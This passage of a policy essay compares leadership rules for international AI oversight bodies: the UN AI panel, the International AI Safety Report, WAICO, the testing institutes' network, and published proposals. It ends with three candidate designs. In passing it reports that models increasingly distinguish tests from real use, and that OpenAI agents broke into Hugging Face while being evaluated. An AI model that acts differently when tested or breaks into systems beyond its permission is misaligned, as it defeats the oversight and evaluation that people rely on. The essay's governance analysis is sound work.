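That gap comes partly from how governments negotiated the resolution. Tony Oweke, who used to represent a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, describes the process in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published in June 2026. Developing countries wanted more say over who sat on the panel and a limited channel for governments to guide its administration. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides could not agree on detailed principles, so they settled for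 a vague text.

At the IPCC and IPBES, its counterpart for biodiversity, the plenary of governments sets the rules of procedure, including those on conflicts of interest and report approval. The UN's AI panel has no plenary, and the resolution does not specify how the panel's rules should be set.

Oweke argues that such bodies need a balance, because the science loses credibility if governments are too involved, and governments may ignore the findings if they are shut out. The panel has accepted the second risk. That choice also weakens the American objection, since authoritarian governments have no plenary in which to wear the scientists down. Saudi Arabia can delay the IPCC's timetable but has no comparable way to delay the panel's next report.

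Publishing quickly also leaves less time for review. Oweke notes that the IPCC's long cycles allow extensive review of drafts, and that the AI panel's short briefs get less scrutiny than its annual reports.

Governments also tried to limit the influence of the UN's own offices over the panel. Oweke says these offices compete for mandates and a shrinking pool of donations, and sometimes lobby governments to favour them. Member states did not want to give the secretariat to the UN's digital office, so they asked for staff from across the UN system, within existing resources. By September, however, the digital office, headed by Amandeep Gill, was coordinating the secretariat, with staff from ITU and UNESCO. According to the panel's press release, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work.

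Those are the same three organisations that reviewed the candidates. If they also review candidates for the next panel, a member who hopes for a second term will have a reason to stay on good terms with them. The resolution neither allows nor forbids reappointment.

### Ties to the industry

There was much less argument about the need to protect the panel from large technology companies. Even so, Oweke counts four members who work mainly for big American technology firms. The two Americans on the panel are both academics, so these four apparently hold other nationalities, and the nationality cap doesn't limit American corporate influence. The cap on employers applies to each firm separately, so it doesn't limit the industry's share of seats either.

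There is a reasonable case for including AI company employees. Their companies own the most powerful systems, and they know things that outsiders can only guess at. But an employee may find it hard to sign a harsh assessment of their own firm, or of a rival that might hire them next.

On 25 September, four days after the brief on OpenAI came out, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed companies it was assessing, OpenAI and Anthropic. A tie to a company's past funder is weaker than a salary from the company. A small number of donors have paid for much of the research on AI risk, and some of them backed one of these companies early on, so a panel without such ties would have to leave out many of the people who know the subject.

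The rules are the larger problem. Members must disclose their conflicts of interest, but the resolution doesn't specify who judges them or when a member should step aside. It requires public disclosure of voluntary contributions but not of members' conflicts, and it encourages contributions from the private sector without excluding AI companies.

### A report with one Chair

The International AI Safety Report is older than the panel, and it gives its Chair more control. The British government commissioned it after hosting the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and picked Bengio to lead it. No governments voted on his appointment, and he has no fixed term. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

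In the second, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), the Chair has "ultimate responsibility" for the report. The Chair and the more than 30 writers had full discretion over its content. Countries take part through an Expert Advisory Panel, to which 29 governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated a member. The 29 governments include China but not the United States. Panel members could give only technical feedback, which the writers used where they thought it appropriate. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed a draft.

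An IPCC Chair can only suggest wording to authors and governments. Bengio and the writers decide the final text of their report, but this gives it less standing, because no government has accepted its conclusions and any government can disown it. The writers also make no specific policy recommendations, although IISD's headline, "Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions", suggests otherwise.

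The arrangement depends heavily on Britain. Nine of the secretariat's 14 people work for the UK AI Security Institute, and the other five are at Mila, the research institute in Quebec that Bengio founded. Britain could withdraw its nine staff without asking anyone, much as NASA closed the office that supported one of the IPCC's working groups in 2025.

Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, so one person has led both of the main international assessments of AI. This helps to avoid duplication. The Safety Report's 2026 edition covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN panel's broader work. But two assessments are a weaker check on each other if the same scientist leads both, and the reasoning in these two overlaps. The Safety Report's "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench poor policies and waiting may leave society exposed, is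 close to the timing problem in the UN panel's preliminary report. Shared leadership also gives a government that distrusts Bengio a reason to dismiss both.

### The institutes that test models

The Safety Report found that testing models before release had become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use. National institutes work on this problem, and ten of them belong to a network that governments established in 2024. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

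The United States was the first chair of the network of national AI institutes, and Britain took over as coordinator in late 2025. The coordinator arranges meetings and joint work, while each institute's staff answer to their own government. At a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, members compared testing tools and discussed how to evaluate AI agents. They also completed the network's first guidance on best practice, which no company has to follow.

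US membership in the network is consistent with the US vote against the UN panel. Lovelace had said that the United States would support cooperation among "like-minded nations", and the network is a small group of mostly allied countries without China.

Among these bodies, only the institutes have public officials testing frontier models, and they mostly depend on companies' permission to do so. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) starts from key AI companies' commitments to give outside evaluators access and discusses how to make the results useful. These commitments are much weaker than an IAEA safeguards agreement, because a company that disliked an institute's findings could offer less access next time.

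The EU comes closest to an exception. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines. But those powers cover only models on the EU market, and the network's coordinator can't use them.

### China's new organisation

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment*, 2026). Eight more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, had signed by the end of the month, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. SESEC reported in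 August that WAICO had not finished settling its leadership.

The 37 signatories include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not the United States or any EU member. Kenya is the only country that has both signed and joined the institutes' network.

The agreement creates only two organs, a Council of all the member states and a Secretariat (Magliveras, 2026). The Council elects a Chairperson "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution", which builds something like nationality rotation into the founding text. The agreement does not define the Chairperson's powers, and Magliveras, a professor of international law, expects the Council's rules of procedure to define them.

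The Council tries for consensus first. If that fails, two thirds of the members present and voting can decide, as long as two thirds of all members are present. If all 37 signatories joined, 25 would be a quorum and 17 of those could decide. But the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. With three members, two would be a quorum, and if one of them abstained, the other could decide alone.

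China would have no veto under these rules, but it would have influence because it designed the organisation and hosts the headquarters. Members pay dues on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union. WAICO may also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the gift does not distort its purposes. *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the Future of AI Governance*, published by the Central European think tank CEIAS, includes differing views on what to expect. One researcher calls China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" so far but thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss it. Another doubts that WAICO is best understood as a body for setting norms.

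WAICO's listed functions are practical, and include matching countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, training people, encouraging open-source work and aligning technical standards. They cover only civilian AI and do not include inspections. But Magliveras thinks WAICO could produce legally binding principles without a new treaty. Those principles would not bind OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, because the United States has not signed, and would constrain Chinese developers only if the Chinese government enforced them.

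## Which leadership arrangements suit an AI oversight body

Governments could give an AI oversight body four jobs:

- Assessing evidence means reading what researchers and companies have found and telling governments what it amounts to.
- Inspecting means testing models and checking the computing sites where companies train them.
- Raising an alarm or ordering a halt means acting on a danger before governments have agreed about it.
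- Joint research means paying for and running shared laboratories.

Each job leaves the leader with a different decision to make.

| Job | What only the leader can decide | How long the decision can wait | Closest existing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess evidence | Which questions to take up, and when to publish | Months | IPCC Chair |
| Inspect | Where to send inspectors, and how to describe what they find | Days or weeks | IAEA Director General |
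| Raise an alarm or order a halt | Whether to act while experts still disagree | Hours or days | WHO Director-General |
| Joint research | Which projects get money, computers and people | A year or more | CERN Director-General |

The WHO's head can raise an alarm, but none of the five leaders can order a company or a government to stop anything. The power to order a halt would be new, with no record to learn from.

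Joint research probably needs its own leader. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that an International AI Agency copy the IAEA's dual mandate to promote and police the technology. The IAEA can do both partly because it does not sell reactors. A body that trained its own frontier models would compete with the companies it inspected, so its head would have a reason to find fault with them.

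### From the job to the powers, and from the powers to the vote

The argument for starting with the job has three premises:

1. Different jobs require different decisions from the person in charge.
2. A leader should have the powers that those decisions require, and no others.
3. The more a leader can hurt a state's interests without its agreement, the more states should have to approve the choice of leader. Any single state should also be less able to reward or punish that leader later.

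If these points hold, governments should first define the leader's job, then decide the leader's powers, and then decide how to elect the leader and for how long. They do not always follow this order. ITER's members agreed on a Japanese Director-General about a year before they signed the treaty that defined the post.

One objection to the first premise is that the jobs overlap. The UN's AI panel has a mandate only to assess evidence, yet its September brief on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face came close to being an alarm. Inspectors also need researchers to design their tests. A real body would therefore do several jobs at once, which is a reason to split the decisions between offices. For example, the person who negotiates access to a company should not also decide whether its model is dangerous. Two senior people can then quarrel, which CERN's two Directors-General avoided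 mainly by getting along.

Limiting leaders to the powers they need assumes that governments know which powers those will be. After it emerged in 1991 that the IAEA had missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme, it took six years for the agency to get wider inspection powers, which is longer than ChatGPT has existed. An AI body might need some powers in reserve from the start, but governments are unlikely to grant open-ended ones. A compromise is to agree in advance that the leader gains a particular power once models can do a particular thing, though this works only for dangers that people have foreseen.

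The states with most to lose from a strong leader will demand a veto before they agree to create the post, so a strong leader whom no state can veto is the least likely outcome. But a veto over the appointment does much less harm than a veto over findings or over a second term. Once a state has accepted a leader for a single fixed term, it can no longer influence that person's career within the body. No selection rule, however, prevents states from punishing the body itself by withholding money or access.

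### Leadership rules in the published proposals

People who propose new AI bodies usually describe the work in detail but say little about the leadership. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) sorted the possible work into four institutions: a commission to assess evidence, an organisation to set standards and perhaps check compliance, a partnership to spread access to AI, and a safety research project. They wanted "a clear buffer" between the commission's experts and policymakers, wide geographical representation in the decision-making bodies, and mostly scientists in the working groups.

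They proposed no way of choosing a head, no voting threshold and no length of term. For the standards organisation, they thought it "unclear what institutional processes would satisfy the demands of legitimacy and effectiveness". Leaving these questions open was reasonable in mid-2023, before any government had opened an AI safety institute.

Belfield's plan has the same gap. His International AI Agency would grow in five phases, from joint testing by national institutes to trial inspections of data centres, and none of them includes creating a board or appointing a head. He does suggest a permanent secretariat for the international AI summits, which the host government of the day would lead.

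Other proposals focus on which states should take the initiative. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a plan by Robinson for the UN to convene an agency, with the United States and China starting talks at once so that a first version could exist by 2028. Bayer (2025), in *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, wants the EU to take the lead because of its regulatory record. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed "a US-led international forum" in the Financial Times in July 2026 and cited the IAEA and the rules for aviation and finance as models. "US-led" could mean an American head, an American chair of the board or merely an American host. An American head would do most to reduce trust in the forum's findings about American companies.

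Two proposals from 2025 are much more detailed. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) is a blueprint written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. The proposed laboratory would build trustworthy AI, mostly for European states, and would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. It would stop companies and governments from developing superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task.

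| Rule | CERN for AI | Draft superintelligence treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Governing body | One political representative per member state, perhaps with a tie-breaking seat for the European Commission | An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China |
| Who appoints the head | The governing body | The Executive Council |
| Votes | Partly weighted by investment, with a weighted supermajority for major decisions | Consensus |
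| Head's term | Not set | Four years, renewable once |
| Removal | The governing body can replace the head | The Council can recall the head |
| What the head can do alone | Run daily work, and hire and dismiss the other directors | Create and close technical divisions, and tighten some limits for thirty days |

The blueprint by Petropoulos and colleagues would give the head the control over senior staff that Bernard Bigot had to demand at ITER. Two boards of independent experts, serving staggered terms, would oversee the laboratory from outside the head's authority, and one would publish parts of its audits. *Building CERN for AI*, a web version of the blueprint from the Centre for Future Generations, leaves the exact size of the supermajority for the founders to settle later. The governance chapter sets no fixed term for the head and no grounds or hearing for dismissal, so the head would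 be as exposed to dismissal as José Bustani was at the chemical weapons body in 2002.

Scher and colleagues set a term for the head but allow a second one, which either government could block. This is ITER's unanimity rule with two members instead of seven, and it meets every condition under which we would expect a leader to court the people who decide on reappointment. They do not specify who nominates candidates, what qualifications candidates need, who takes over if the head dies, or whether a recall requires a reason. Because the Council acts by consensus, apparently neither government could recall the head alone.

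The most original provision in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty concerns limits on training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. The treaty would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for runs above 10^22. Scher and colleagues estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls to about a third each year, so a run one hundred times smaller would do the same work after a little over four years. Because a fixed limit would soon be useless, the head could lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Each government could also veto the technical body's decisions, and the draft leaves unclear whether it could do so within the thirty days.

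### One finding, five arrangements

Suppose an AI oversight body copies the leadership rules of one of the five bodies and has inspectors with the right to test models. The inspectors find that a model due for release in three weeks can break into the control systems of power stations with very little human help. The model's developer is based in the state that pays a quarter of the body's budget. Officials from that state object that the test was unrealistic and that publishing the results would help attackers and the developer's competitors.

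| Arrangement | Who can publish | Who can block | How long it takes | The leader afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | The scientists, as a research result | A majority of the Council | Weeks, for scientific review | Safe unless two thirds of all members vote for dismissal |
| IAEA | The Director General tells the Board, which decides on public release | Nobody can block the report, but 18 of 35 Board members can block a verdict | About two weeks if the Board hurries | The state needs eleven allies to block another term |
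| WHO | The Director-General | Nobody | About a week | Needs the Assembly's votes for a second term |
| IPCC | The authors, after somebody else has published the evidence | Any government, in the summary | Years | Safe, with only one term to serve |
| ITER | The Director-General, in practice with the Council's consent | In practice, any member | Months | Any member can refuse an extension |

Only the WHO's and the IAEA's rules would reliably produce a warning before the release. The WHO's head could act within days over the state's objection. But a head hoping for a second term could keep the finding from the expert committee, and then nobody outside the organization would know about it.

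The IAEA's reporting process makes it harder to keep a finding quiet, because the inspectors' report goes through a deputy and rules require the head to tell the Board about serious matters. In 2025 the Board reached a verdict twelve days after Rafael Grossi's report on Iran, which the inspectors had spent six months preparing. The Board's papers are confidential until it releases them, but they usually leak, so a state that objected probably could not keep the finding out of the news.

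This precedent is weaker than it looks. The IAEA's largest funder, the United States, has nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not oblige nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections. Mohamed ElBaradei contradicted Washington about Iraq but never about an American site. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) points out that states with a Security Council veto can also shield themselves or their allies from referral and sanctions after a verdict.

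CERN's rules would protect its head well, but by treating the finding as ordinary science. CERN's Convention requires it to publish its results, which suits a collider, but a full account of how the model attacked a power station would show others how to do it. At the IPCC, the objecting state could have the sentence removed from the summary, and the Chair would keep the job mainly because nobody would think the Chair responsible. An inspectorate modelled on ITER would probably depend on testers lent or paid by the company's own government.

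Both detailed proposals would give the largest funders formal power over the oversight body. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would pay the whole regular budget, so the objecting state would be one of them. It could refuse to approve a surprise inspection or veto an order to pause the model. But it could not hide the finding from its rival, because the technical body must pass everything it learns to both governments, and a government might fear that more than a public announcement. In the European blueprint, votes partly follow investment, so the largest funder would have the most votes on whether to replace the head.

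None of these arrangements protects the budget. If the objecting state stopped paying, the body would lose a quarter of its income, and under the draft treaty it might lose half. The WHO dismissed hundreds of staff after its largest funder left. An AI body could limit the damage by capping each state's share and collecting contributions several years ahead, though a determined state could still refuse to pay the next instalment.

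### Where the analogies break

IAEA inspectors look for material that governments control or license, whereas a few companies hold the frontier AI models. Belfield pointed out in 2024 that, until recently, governments had learned about new models only when a company announced them or chose to give notice. A model can do harm before its release. For example, agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was evaluating them. An overseer who acted only when a company released a product could miss such harm, so the head would need the right to enter companies while they are developing models.

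Testing is also less certain than weighing uranium. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that IAEA safeguards rest on physical measurement and finds no equivalent for AI capabilities. Without one, an "IAEA for AI" would lack what makes the IAEA credible. Belfield replies that training is physical even if the finished model is not, because it takes specialised chips, buildings and power. He expects that by 2030 the largest training run could use five gigawatts, as much as the biggest nuclear power stations produce. This would help inspectors find an undeclared training run, but it would not show them what the model can do, which is the question in the thought experiment.

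ElBaradei's staff could show that a signature on the Niger letters was false. AI test results are easier to dispute, because a tester may miss an ability by not trying hard enough or find one only by setting up an artificial situation. An objecting state could therefore attack the test as well as the verdict, so the head of an AI oversight body needs a procedure for repeating tests and publishing disagreement among the testers. The head also needs informants. The IAEA learned about secret work in Iraq and Iran partly from intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, and Scher and colleagues propose giving whistleblowers anonymous channels, legal protection and asylum.

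Voting among member states would work differently for AI than it does at the IAEA, because few states host frontier AI companies. Many IAEA members have nuclear plants, so they know that the rules they impose will also apply to them. Belfield expects frontier regulation to concern five to ten companies, most of them in the United States or China. In an assembly of 190 states, nearly all the votes would belong to governments with no such companies to inspect. Those governments would bear some of the danger but none of the burden of strict rules. A veto would protect the two host states from being outvoted, but it would also create the problem described in the thought experiment.

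Pace is another difference. Ho and colleagues observed in 2023 that models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. The IAEA's Board normally holds about five regular meetings a year, so a company could finish testing a model and release it between two meetings of a similar board. The head would have to act between meetings, under rules the board had set in advance. Ho and colleagues suggested that small groups of frontier states might have to handle urgent risks first.

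Secrecy does not rule out inspection, since the IAEA already protects commercial and industrial secrets. But an AI model is a set of files, so an inspector could copy it, which is not possible with an enrichment plant. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a frontier model's files can reach terabytes, which may make unauthorised copying easier to notice. It is harder to control what an inspector remembers about training methods, which would be very useful to a competitor. Some models also have military uses, so a government could invoke national security to protect a company's trade secrets, and outsiders could not check the claim.

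Because of these differences, some researchers have concluded that no existing body is a good template. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Vermeer, who compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering and found that none was a perfect fit for AI and that the useful lessons depend on which risk materialises. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* reviews seven models and gives criticisms of each. An article on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, still describes the IAEA as instructive because its members built ways to both promote and restrain the same technology.

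Sceptics are right that whole institutions are hard to transfer to AI oversight, but individual rules transfer more easily. A non-renewable term, for example, affects a leader's motives in much the same way whether inspectors are counting centrifuges or testing software.

### The American objection

The Trump administration rejects global AI governance. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an Under Secretary of State, urged governments to see AI through "the lens of opportunity" and to pursue "innovation sovereignty" through partnerships among free-market economies. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the United States attended the UN's Geneva dialogue the following month only at the working level, and that its delegate stressed adoption and economic growth.

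This position has a serious argument behind it. An international body with authority over frontier AI would mostly constrain American companies, and most of the governments voting in it would not profit from those companies' success. Some would be rivals that gain from any delay. Americans could not vote the body's head out of office. If the head mistakenly stopped a useful medical model, for instance, the people who lost out would have no obvious way to complain.

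The argument works better against a body that can order a halt and gives each state one vote than against an inspectorate that can only report. It also assumes that the United States can manage the danger alone. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. An administration that wanted American companies to slow down would need a way to check that China's were doing the same.

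Some American companies have moved further than their government. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reported that in May OpenAI supported a body that the United States would lead and China would join. In June, Altman and other chief executives proposed a standards forum to G7 leaders, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight caught up. Stokel-Walker (2026) noted in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis backed the idea but had not helped work out the details. Companies may sincerely want an overseer but prefer one whose standards they helped write.

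China's position is more favourable to a UN body. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) says Beijing does not oppose international oversight within the UN. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025), co-led by a Chinese academic and a Cambridge academic, argues that AI's risks cross borders and that national rules struggle to contain them. Its contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and the model developer MiniMax. China risks little by supporting oversight in general while the United States refuses, and Beijing has not had to say whether foreign inspectors could enter a Chinese laboratory.

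Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, oppose letting a few companies or powerful states decide AI's direction. They want governments to start building an international agency now. But without the US government's consent, such an agency could not enter American AI companies' laboratories, even if its charter granted access.

### Three candidate designs

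The designs below cover different jobs, and governments could create more than one. The figures for terms and deadlines are starting points for negotiation.

| | Alert panel | Inspectorate | Two-power halt authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Assess evidence and warn | Test models and check computing sites | Pause dangerous training or releases |
| Selection | Members elect two co-chairs by majority | Specialists shortlist three applicants; the board appoints by two thirds of votes cast, or by a majority after 60 days | The United States and China agree on a head from a third country |
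| Term | Three years, once | Seven years, once | Five years, once |
| Authority | Publish warnings, and name companies that withhold evidence | Choose what to inspect, and send findings to every member at once | Order a pause of up to 30 days |
| Safeguards | Recorded dissent; an outside judge of conflicts of interest | Dismissal only for misconduct, after a hearing; a cap on each state's share of the budget | Three scientists must confirm the danger within 72 hours; neither state can veto the pause |
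| Main weakness | Sees only what others disclose | Needs the host states to let it in | The two states could agree to hide a danger |

The alert panel would be the easiest to set up because the UN's AI panel already does much of the work. It would need a clear voting rule for warnings. Any ten of its 40 members should be able to force a vote within two days, so that a co-chair could not keep a question off the agenda as a WHO Director-General can. Single terms matter less here because the co-chairs control so little, but they would still keep the panel from becoming identified with one scientist. No government would have to admit an inspector, so the United States could not stop the panel by staying away. The panel would not learn about models that a company kept for internal use unless an employee spoke up.

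The inspectorate would select its head from a technical shortlist, as CERN does, and lower the voting threshold in successive rounds, as the WHO does. States that host frontier companies would have permanent seats on the board but no veto. Before releasing a finding, the head would give the company concerned and its government 72 hours to correct errors and remove details that would help attackers. The full finding would then go to all members, and a short summary to the public. A chief scientist with a separate fixed term could attach a disagreement to any finding. For two years after leaving, the head would draw a salary and could not work for a member government or an AI company.

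A head who understood AI when appointed might no longer understand it by the end of a seven-year term. Hiring enough testers at the salaries AI companies pay would also be difficult. The larger problem is getting inspectors into the companies. Belfield proposes offering access to advanced chips to states that accept inspections, which might bring in most of the world. The offer would not persuade the United States, whose export controls already determine who gets many of those chips. An inspectorate limited to willing states might therefore have few frontier companies to inspect, even if its rules were excellent.

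The halt authority is based on the same premise as Scher and colleagues' draft, that nothing works without Washington and Beijing, but three of the rules differ. The head could not serve a second term, so neither government could use reappointment as a reward or a threat. A recall would need both governments and a hearing. A pause would last its full 30 days even if one government objected, then lapse unless both agreed to extend it. Because a month's delay is expensive for a company racing its competitors, the scientists who confirm the danger would come from a list that both governments had approved in advance.

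Each government might accept the head's power to order a pause because it would also apply to the other's companies. Other countries would have no vote on who becomes head and no right to see the evidence, although a dangerous model could cause harm anywhere. If both governments wanted to keep a finding secret, perhaps because each had a similar model, the head could order a pause but could not tell anyone else why.
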